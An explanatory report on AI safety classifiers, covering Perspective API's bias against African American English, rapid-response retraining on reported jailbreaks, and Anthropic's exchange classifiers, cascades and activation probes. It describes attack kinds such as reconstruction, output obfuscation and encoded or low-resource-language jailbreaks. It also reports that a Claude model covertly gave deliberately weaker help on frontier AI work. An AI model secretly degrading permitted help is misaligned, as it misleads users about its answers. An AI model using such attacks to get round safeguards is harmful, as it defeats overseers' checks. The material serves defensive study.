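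Jigsaw's documentation gives a more favorable picture of Perspective. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites AUCs between 0.96 and 1.0 for every identity term in Jigsaw's English tests, and takes them as a sign that Perspective was unbiased. But AUC measures only how often toxic texts score higher than harmless ones. Suppose harmless sentences about one group score 0.6, harmless sentences about everyone else score 0.1, and all toxic sentences score 0.9. The AUC is perfect, yet a publisher that blocks everything scoring above 0.5 would block every harmless sentence about the first group.

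### Bias against a dialect

Those tests also inserted identity words into standard English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave 95% to a version with a mild swear word that speakers of the dialect use harmlessly, though neither sentence names a group.

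Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two sets of tweets that researchers often used, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. Both made far more false positives on the dialect than on English associated with white speakers:

| Training data | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Inoffensive tweet called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
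| 100,000 tweets | Acceptable tweet called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These rates may be too low for the dialect because they were calculated as if the human labels were correct. Sap and colleagues separately asked people to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another saw the text and its likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in the other two. The researchers also told those two groups that some words are harmless within the community, so part of the difference may come from that hint. Still, people who don't know a dialect will probably mislabel some of it.

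The evidence about Perspective itself is more mixed. Its scores correlated with the dialect at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled datasets, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets. This suggests that the average effect in everyday use is small, though it could still be large for particular expressions.

The problem extended beyond those two datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the same bias in all of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews later work, including a finding that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

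Jigsaw's remedy for "gay" wouldn't fix this by itself. It worked because the existing labels were mostly right and the harmless uses were missing. If people have labelled harmless tweets as offensive, someone has to correct those labels, preferably someone who knows the dialect.

### Silent updates and the end of Perspective

Developers of language models later used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data and to grade their models' answers. Its false positives could therefore remove harmless writing by the affected groups, and a test graded by Perspective would not reveal the loss.

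Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They criticise Jigsaw for retraining it without letting users choose a fixed version or see a log of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Some of these changes may have corrected false positives, but nobody outside Jigsaw could tell which complaints, if any, had led to them. Jigsaw also published too little about its annotators for outsiders to find the cause of the remaining bias.

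Hartmann and colleagues credit Jigsaw with publishing its early failures and running a public competition on identity bias, which they call rare for a commercial provider. They also warn that Perspective's faults are easier to see than those of competitors that disclosed less. The competition shows that organisers can choose to focus a contest on false positives.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun the 2017 sentences unless Jigsaw releases the models. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to study the old results but not test new sentences.

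### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Perspective showed a score to anyone who tried the demo, but one of the safeguards in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, gave users no sign that it had acted. When users asked for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them, Fable would still answer but give deliberately weaker help. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, its published safety documentation. For cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, Fable openly switched users to a less powerful model.

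Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, a figure that doesn't separate correct interventions from mistaken ones.

AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked on AI for science at Anthropic, warned that the limits would also slow AI research on diseases such as cancer.

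Jeremy Howard of the nonprofit research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its top model for its own frontier research while preventing others from doing the same, so the technology would still advance and power would become more concentrated. He suggested instead that the leading lab agree not to use its best model for such work, while everyone else could.

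Anthropic defended the restriction partly by citing its terms of service, which forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models. It also cited national security. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the safeguards kept adversaries from, for example, using Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic said most coding and machine-learning work was unaffected.

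Anthropic gave a more technical reason for the secrecy in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, and Anthropic could release it quickly with "very few false positives".

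An attacker who can't tell whether a request triggered the safeguard will have a harder time finding a way around it. But secrecy also prevents users from checking the claim about false positives. A researcher who got a weak answer might conclude that Fable was bad at the task. The critics Goldman quotes object to the policy, but none gives an example of a harmless request that Fable answered badly because of it.

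By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible that week. Flagged requests would switch openly to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Developers using the API, which lets software send requests to Claude, would get a reason for each refusal.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic would still downgrade some requests, and the announcement mentions no change to the classifier's threshold. Willison welcomed the new visibility but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether. If visible safeguards do need to cover more requests, making them visible could block more harmless ones. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, though users would now know about them and could complain.

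### What a usable report needs

Users can report a refusal only if they know it happened. The message should make clear that a safeguard intervened, even if another model then answers. For the same reason, a publisher that holds back a comment should tell the comment's author.

A refusal should include a reason code, a short label for the policy or classifier responsible. Suppose a nurse asks about the signs of a painkiller overdose and receives a code for biological weapons. The developer then knows which classifier to examine, and the nurse knows the refusal was probably a mistake. The code should also identify the classifier's version, so that staff can reproduce the error after an update. A broad category gives an attacker fairly little help, whereas an exact score would show whether each new wording came closer to the threshold.

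The user then needs a way to appeal, but Jiang and Vosoughi point out that automated moderation often doesn't provide one. An appeal can help the person affected and give the developer a harmless example close to the classifier's boundary. The reviewer needs enough context to recognise that the example is harmless. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, people judged the same tweets differently once they knew the dialect or the author's likely race, so a reviewer without that information could repeat the classifier's mistake. Reviewers also have to expect appeals from attackers trying to get harmful requests approved.

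Finally, the developer needs the user's consent to keep the text. Without the text, staff may be unable to reproduce the error or add the example to the next version's training data. But the nurse's chat might describe a patient, and a programmer's might contain a company's code. Users should be able to submit only the blocked message or remove private details first, and the developer should tell them how long it will keep the text. Hartmann and colleagues warn that collecting more context also means holding more personal data about people who may be least able to bear the risk.

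Anthropic's June announcement covers the visible refusal and, for API users, the reason, but doesn't mention an appeal or permission to keep the text. Hartmann and colleagues also want providers of such tools to publish audit findings and the changes made in response. A developer could do the same for appeals by reporting how many it upheld in each category and which version contains the fix.

A developer can't calculate a false-positive rate from appeals, because many affected users won't appeal and some groups may be less willing than others to share their text. To estimate how many of its blocks are mistakes, the developer has to have qualified people judge a random sample of blocked requests, drawn within its privacy rules.

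## Retraining a classifier on reported failures

A confirmed jailbreak or an upheld appeal gives the developer one text that the classifier got wrong. Adding only that text to the training data achieves little, because the next person can change the subject or wording and get the same result. Developers therefore use a language model to turn the report into hundreds or thousands of similar examples, and retrain the classifier on those. When this takes only hours or days, researchers call it rapid response.

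### The procedure

Details differ between developers, but a typical round looks like this:

1. Staff confirm the report and describe what the classifier missed.
2. A language model writes variations. If the report concerns a new jailbreak method, they keep the method and change the harmful request. If it concerns a topic that the rules left out, they keep the topic and change the wording.
3. A second model or a person labels each variation and removes the unusable ones.
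4. The language model adds harmless look-alikes, which share the method or the topic but ask for nothing dangerous.
5. The developer retrains the classifier on the new examples together with the old training data.
6. The developer resets the threshold and runs the old test sets, which contain past attacks and harmless texts.
7. A version that passes goes into the product. One that fails goes back to step 2, or to someone who can work out what went wrong.

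Without harmless look-alikes in its training data, the classifier could repeat Perspective's mistake with the word "gay". If every training example with a certain role-play is harmful, the classifier can learn to block the role-play itself, even when someone is using it to write a detective story.

The old data in step 5 keeps the classifier from forgetting attacks it could already recognise.

### Testers against each new version

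In 2019, researchers were already using successful attacks to retrain classifiers that detect abuse in online conversations. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would mark as safe but would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. Workers saw each verdict and could try again once. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and let workers attack the new version. From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both the original classifier and the latest one.

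As a control, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to fool, and trained other classifiers on those. About 18% of these messages contained profanity, compared with 1 to 3% of the messages written as attacks. The researchers compared the classifiers by their F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches and P is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. On attacks from all three rounds, the classifier that had trained on attacks scored 67.6 out of 100, and the one that had trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. The first had some advantage because its training data and the test came from the same rounds. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that a developer can't replace attack reports with more examples of obvious abuse.

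In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four larger rounds on hate speech, in which 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries. Annotators could fool the classifier by getting hateful text past it or by making it flag something harmless. From the second round on, half the entries were altered copies of others, with just enough changed to reverse the correct label. For example, an annotator could turn an attack on a minority into one on the local council, which is not hate speech.

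| Round | Offensive messages that got past the classifiers (Dinan and colleagues) | Entries the classifier got wrong (Vidgen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 76.8%, now as replies in a conversation | 27.7% |

In round 3, Dinan and colleagues' original and retrained classifiers judged the same messages. The original would have let through about 83% of them, and the retrained version let through 19%. Workers running out of ideas could partly explain the fall over the first three rounds, but it wouldn't explain this difference.

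In the fourth round, workers instead had to continue an existing conversation, and most of their messages got past the classifier. It had learned to judge messages one at a time, so it could miss an encouraging reply that was dangerous only because someone had just asked whether to hurt themselves. More examples of single messages would not have fixed this. The researchers got better results by changing the classifier's design so that it read the conversation too.

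The error rate of Vidgen and colleagues' classifier hardly changed between the last two rounds, but the annotators had become more skilled by then and were using real hate forums for inspiration, so the two rates are hard to compare. The researchers also tested every version on the same entries from round 4, which avoids this problem. Most of the improvement on those entries came from adding the round 2 data to training, which raised the average F1 for hateful and harmless entries from 61 to 75. Adding the round 3 data raised it only to 76.

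On HateCheck, a separate collection of 3,728 short texts, accuracy rose from 60% for the first version to 95% for the fourth. Perspective scored 77% overall and got only 48% of the harmless texts right. HateCheck isn't a fully independent test, because in round 2 the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses in hate speech classifiers, and HateCheck tests for similar ones.

### One example of each attack

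Vidgen's annotators worked for four months, which is far too long for a developer whose classifier has a known weakness. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do most of the writing instead. They used six known families of jailbreak and three chatbots, with Llama Guard 2 checking users' messages. For each family, a language model read a successful example, summarised how it worked and made 1,000 attempts at writing imitations aimed at other harmful requests.

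The researchers then compared five ways to use these imitations, and retraining the classifier worked best. With a single example from each family, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on variants absent from the training data. A filter made of text patterns also stopped most attacks of the same kinds, but did considerably worse on the variants.

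To find out how much the imitations mattered, Peng and colleagues trained another classifier on the original examples alone, repeated until the dataset was just as large. Across both kinds of test, 12% of attacks succeeded against this classifier, compared with about 1.3% against the one trained on the full set of imitations. Both had the same amount of training data, so the improvement must come from the data's variety. The choice of language model to write the imitations mattered less. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily across the models in between.

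A retrained classifier could also stop more attacks by blocking more of everything. The researchers guarded against this by setting the new threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Refusals of harmless WildChat questions rose only slightly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the retraining data included harmless WildChat questions and Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on any.

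Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response is the wrong defence when a single answer can cause serious damage, because the new version comes after a jailbreak has already succeeded. Rapid response suits harms that require a long series of answers. It also depends on the developer finding out about the jailbreak, and the experiment assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers after sending them.

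### Anthropic's split by date

The unseen variants in that experiment came from the researchers, who chose how far each one departed from the original. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report describes a test on attacks that outsiders devised. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the invited bounty for its prototype and split them into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on the earlier half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on those variations. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If the halves were equal, roughly 880 prompts succeeded before retraining and 42 after.

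Anthropic doesn't define success for this test. The starting figure of 11% is far above the 0.5% Sharma and colleagues found when they replayed bounty queries, so the two tests probably measure different things. The 20-fold reduction is more informative than either percentage alone.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deployment could add days. Quicker triage and release would therefore shorten the time people can use a public jailbreak before the fix arrives much more than faster training would.

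Splitting the data by date makes this test more convincing than the usual random split would. A tester who finds a promising approach may send 50 slightly different prompts in an afternoon. A random split puts about half of them in the training data and half in the test, and recognising near copies then raises the classifier's score. A split by date keeps nearly all such groups on one side, so the classifier is tested on what people tried next, as it would be after a developer releases a fix.

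Vidgen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with annotators. Their classifier did well in round 2 when the same annotators had written both the training and the test entries, but performance dropped substantially when they kept some annotators' work out of training. They held out some annotators in all later tests, and a developer with enough reports could hold out some testers in the same way.

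New attacks differ more from old ones over longer periods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A random split would have hidden this decline by putting attacks from December into the training data. However, most of the jailbreaks simulate real use. The researchers drew about 3,000 of them from 76 attacks on a public website, according to each attack's popularity on a given day.

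Weekly retraining nearly removed the decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% without retraining. Weekly retraining worked even when the detector labelled the new data itself, because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's version to recognise most of this week's. With monthly retraining and human labels for only the first week of data, almost all of the benefit disappeared.

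Neither test included attackers who responded to the retrained classifier. The bounty participants had written their later prompts against the old system, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. Dinan's crowdworkers attacked each new version, and in the second round 31% of their messages still got through. So Anthropic's 0.53% is probably lower than the rate skilled testers could reach after a few days with the new classifier.

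### Old reports as a regression test

Developers can use reported jailbreaks for regression testing, the software practice of checking after every change that past bugs have not come back. Anthropic assembled a set of jailbreaks from outside testing of an early version of its classifiers, keeping only attacks that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Its earlier system blocked 93.1% of them, and the version it was preparing for release in May 2025 blocked 98.3%.

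A test set of past failures favours the new version. Dinan and colleagues' original classifier caught none of the attacks they collected, because they kept only messages that fooled it. Any different classifier will catch some of those messages, even if it is no better overall. A high score on past failures is therefore modest evidence of improvement, but a falling score is a clear sign that the latest change has brought back an old failure.

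Anthropic's figures are also hard to interpret because the company doesn't explain how the earlier system blocked so many attacks from a set of past successes, or say whether the new system was trained on those same attacks. If it was, the 98.3% figure partly reflects memorization of those attacks. Developers can avoid this uncertainty by reserving some reports for testing only.

### A company that retrains within a day

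Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, has used a largely automated version of the procedure in a commercial guardrail since April 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Some of them work for Sangfor, and most of their figures come from the company's own tests.

A round of retraining begins with at least 30 examples of a failure. Some come from customers, such as a bank that noticed the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor also searches its traffic for groups of conversations that differ in meaning from everything in the training data, and staff decide whether each group is a new kind of harm or only a new trend. Language models then generate about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless.

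The current guardrail classifies each example eight times. Sangfor keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong even once or classifies with low confidence, along with some of the easy ones. In the gambling round, training on the difficult examples alone gave an F1 of 90.1. Adding a selection of easy ones raised it to 98.6, slightly higher than training on all 4,000 examples.

The retrained guardrail then has to pass a test before release:

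| Result | What happens next |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | The language models write new examples |
| F1 of at least 95, and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything in between | Extra training on the remaining errors, then another test |

Staff take over if a threat fails twice. The test compares scores on earlier threats only with those of the previous version, so a score could in principle fall by 4 points at every release without failing. This didn't happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report, where the score on the first threat stayed between 95 and 97.

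A round takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training, and about two of those hours are human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. The count starts when staff take up a failure, so it excludes any time the attack went unnoticed. Between April and June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

Ming and colleagues also found that their small guardrail beat several larger public ones on the new threats. On one of those threats, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 and the retrained guardrail scored 99. That part of the comparison means little, because Llama Guard 3's policy may not forbid such statements.

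Sangfor could also automate the start of a retraining round, but it deliberately leaves that step to a person. Otherwise, someone could submit 30 harmless messages about a competitor's product as attacks, and the next version of the classifier would learn to block messages about that product.

### Attacks unlike any reported

Retraining helps much less against attacks that have little in common with earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested their weekly retrained detector on two families of computer-generated jailbreaks that its training data didn't contain. The detector caught 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers in one family and 10% in the other.

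Sangfor's results include a similar case for requests disguised in mathematical notation, one of its six threats. The guardrail's F1 on these requests was 58 before any retraining and 69 after five rounds of retraining on other threats. It reached 97 only after a round on the notation itself.

Anthropic is more optimistic and expects its system to become more robust over time, because training against one category of jailbreak can also protect against new ones. It cites the high refusal rate in Sharma and colleagues' test with held-out attack methods. That result is compatible with the others if the held-out methods were more similar to Anthropic's training data than the computer-generated families were to ordinary jailbreaks. No one has a good measure of how different two attacks are, so a developer can't know in advance which result to expect. Anthropic also says that some future attacks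 will get around retraining completely and require other defences.

An unfamiliar attack may also fail to trigger a round of retraining. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guardrail that updates itself when an input looks unlike its training data. It adapted to most new jailbreaks quickly, with a median of two update steps. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation, it never started to adapt, because the texts looked like ordinary messages. Their explanation is plausible, although they were comparing the guardrail with their own system.

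Retraining also works less well for attacks in languages with little training data. *AdaptiveGuard* learned more slowly from attacks in Zulu and often levelled off at a lower success rate. The one threat that Sangfor's system couldn't handle was also an attack in such a language. The models that write the training examples are weak in these languages, so the classifier learns from poor imitations of real attacks. A developer may need fluent speakers to write the examples.

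Piet and colleagues suggest a separate monitor to find new attacks. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the monitor tests whether the same method works with other harmful requests on a spare model. In the two attack families that the detector had mostly missed, the monitor caught 79% of successful prompts in one and 51% in the other. Its false-positive rate was 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless chats, so the researchers recommend using it to alert analysts and advise against letting it retrain the classifier on its own.

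### More harmless requests blocked

In Anthropic's test, retraining also made the classifier stricter about ordinary science. The share of graduate-level biology questions it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are much closer to the forbidden subjects than everyday chats are, so the figures are a poor guide to how often most users would be blocked, but a biologist would notice the increase. Anthropic thinks that training on more harmless examples from advanced biology can probably solve the problem, but it reports no test of that.

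Anthropic also doesn't say whether it adjusted the threshold to keep false positives steady, as Peng and colleagues did. Some of the 20-fold improvement may therefore come from the classifier blocking more of everything, though an increase of 3.6 percentage points is probably too small to explain much of it. This would be more of a concern for a developer that retrains every few weeks, because small increases could add up.

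Something like this happened to Dinan and colleagues. After three rounds, their classifier caught 86% of the offensive comments in the original Wikipedia test, up from 82%, but the share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85% to 71%. By these figures, it flagged about two and a half times as many harmless comments as before. The harmless examples they had added were friendly conversations about hobbies, which don't look much like attacks.

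The second version of Vidgen and colleagues' classifier was also worse than the first at recognising harmless texts, and got only 67% of those in HateCheck right. Nearly two-thirds of the entries from round 1 were hateful, and the annotators hadn't yet written any altered copies. The fourth version, which had trained on thousands of these copies, got 93% right. Other new data was added to the training set at the same time, so the copies may not explain all of the improvement.

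With suitable look-alikes, retraining can reduce false positives. Sangfor's guardrail blocked 67% of the harmless messages in the role-play test before the round on role-play and 1.7% afterwards, when it still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. Its F1 scores on six general tests stayed roughly level over all six rounds, but F1 can hide small changes in the false-positive rate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would hardly affect F1 on a test with many harmful texts, yet it would block about 4,000 more of every million harmless chats.

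Cunningham and colleagues list two improvements for future versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The training data could better represent real traffic, and it could include synthetic examples written to teach the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. Upheld appeals could be the starting point for those synthetic examples.

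## Redesigning a classifier when retraining is not enough

Retraining can't fix a classifier that never receives the information it needs. Dinan and colleagues' classifier had this problem with conversations until they changed its input. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were similarly limited, because one classifier read only the user's input and the other only the model's answer. Constitutional Classifiers++, the replacement Anthropic presented in January 2026, reads the two together.

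### Why separate checks miss some harm

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they should hurt themselves. A classifier shouldn't block the question, because the person needs a reply. It also shouldn't block every answer that reads "Yes, go ahead", because that answer is fine when someone asks whether to take up running, even though it is dangerous as a reply to the question about self-harm.

Two separate classifiers can't apply this rule. If x is the input and y the output, they block an exchange when

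f(x) > a or g(y) > b,

where f and g are the scores and a and b the thresholds. If the system allows the question when the answer is kind, then f(x) is below its threshold. If it allows "Yes, go ahead" after a question about running, then g(y) is below its threshold too. The system must therefore also allow the dangerous combination. Retraining changes f and g, but the developer still has to choose between blocking the question for everyone, blocking the answer for everyone, and letting the combination through. An exchange classifier computes a single score, h(x, y), which can be high for the combination and low for each half in other conversations.

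In the first version, Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts to get an encoded answer, but it had to predict from the request alone what the answer would look like. Participants in the public demo still succeeded by using encodings that got past the output classifier.

Anthropic later named two kinds of attack that the first version was still vulnerable to. A reconstruction attack splits harmful information into pieces that look harmless and has the model put them back together. An output obfuscation attack makes the model disguise a harmful answer so it looks harmless to a classifier that reads only the answer.

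These attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Some attacks reduced accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%. Guessing would score about 25%. An attacker may therefore get past the classifier but receive bad advice. However, the loss varied a lot between attacks, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

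### The exchange classifier

The exchange classifier judges the model's answer in the context of the whole conversation, and can still stop the answer partway through. To compare it with the old design, Cunningham and colleagues had outside testers attack both and counted the "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

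Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers, and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell from 18.7 to 8.9 per million queries, which supports Anthropic's statement that the new design cut successful attacks by more than half.

The counts are small, though. If the two designs were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. That calculation also assumes that queries are independent, but one skilled tester may send thousands and account for several of the discoveries. The argument about what separate classifiers can't detect is a better reason for the redesign than these counts.

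The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computing power than the two classifiers it replaced. Anthropic made the next changes mainly to reduce the computing power required.

### Two stages instead of one

In a cascade, a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute, which makes the final decision. A false alarm in the first stage takes some extra computing time but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal, so the developer can set the first stage's threshold low.

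The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of exchanges that the first one escalates. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, a million exchanges cost:

| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total |
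|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier reads everything | none | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade, 10% escalated | 333,000 | 100,000 | 433,000 |
| Nearly free first stage, 5.5% escalated | about 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |

The cascade cuts compute by more than half, and the first stage accounts for 77% of what remains. Escalating only 5% of exchanges would therefore save just another 50,000 units. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that required less compute. The last row shows the effect of the one it eventually used.

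Measured computation fell by more than this example suggests, from 150% of the old design's to 27.8%, a drop of over four-fifths. The cascade also came with updated classifiers and more efficient software, so the two-stage structure accounts for only part of the reduction.

A cascade can miss attacks that its second stage would have caught, because the second stage only sees what the first escalates. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. In Anthropic's tests, however, the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities stayed almost the same, at 8.8 per million queries, when the cascade replaced the single exchange classifier.

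### A probe inside the model

While a language model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation.

Anthropic's probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its score at token t is

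zₜ = a · hₜ + b,

where hₜ contains the activations from all layers, and training sets the weights a and the constant b. A higher score means that the exchange looks more harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues then average the scores over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σ zₖ, summed over k = t − M + 1, …, t.

The researchers found that averaging scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 6, the average is about −3.4, so a single odd word won't stop a harmless answer. In the first version, one token scoring above the threshold was enough to stop an answer. For live use, they replaced the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

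Training the probe raises another problem. The label covers the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless sentences. If the same opening appears in both harmful and harmless examples, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate for text that contains nothing dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position its own weight in the training loss:

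L = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), summed over t = M, …, T,

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over s = M, …, T.

BCE is the same penalty for wrong estimates as in the first version, y is the correct label, and σ turns a score into a probability. The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1.

In an exchange with three positions whose averaged scores are −4, 0 and 4, the weights are about 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%. If the exchange is harmful, the low score at the beginning adds almost nothing to the training penalty, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly the whole penalty comes from the confident false alarm at the end, which is appropriate for a system in which one alarm can stop the answer.

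The averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. They also did better than the method from the first version, which trained on the highest score so far.

Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, to show how little computation a probe needs. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

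Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, a lower rate than for the smaller of the cascade's two classifiers and slightly higher than for the larger one. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used in training, so the probe could not benefit from learning a particular person's habits.

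However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. A low refusal rate on everyday chats could therefore hide a higher one for chemists and biologists.

Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final answer. The test on 7,000 exchanges can't settle this, because it replayed existing attacks, so attackers couldn't adapt to the probe. Red-teaming of the finished system provides better evidence, since testers could keep changing their attacks.

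A probe works only with the model whose activations it reads, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model, whereas it can use the same separate classifier to guard several models. A flaw that testers find in one probe may not exist in the next.

### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates those above a threshold. A separate classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then reads the exchange. The system combines both scores:

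z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −3. The combined score is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −3) = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the system would let the exchange through, although the probe alone would have blocked it. If the classifier's score were −2, the combined score would be 0.2 and the system would block the exchange.

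Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the red-teamers' attacks by suspiciousness. The probe and the larger classifier agreed less often than the two text-reading classifiers did. Adding the probe to the larger classifier also stopped considerably more attacks than adding the smaller classifier did.

The researchers chose the best weights using the same attacks they reported results on, which makes a combination look slightly better than it is. The effect is probably minor here, because equal weights worked almost as well.

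The experiments also suggested that a probe and a classifier together could be more robust than the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. On live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, so the fraction was closer to an eighteenth. The final system still used only about an eighth as much compute as the cascade and about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

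### What the testers found

Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability (about 0.005 per thousand queries), which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak before publication.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Live queries refused |
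|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability. If the system were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, a result this good would occur by chance about one time in seven.

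The absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence still. At the 2025 demo's rate of one undisputed universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, testers who put in 1,736 hours would find none about 60% of the time. The comparison is rough because the demo had different questions and gave faster feedback, but it shows 1,736 hours is not very long to search for something so rare.

Anthropic also changed its bounty before testing the cascade and the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000. These changes should have helped testers, so the low vulnerability rate is more impressive.

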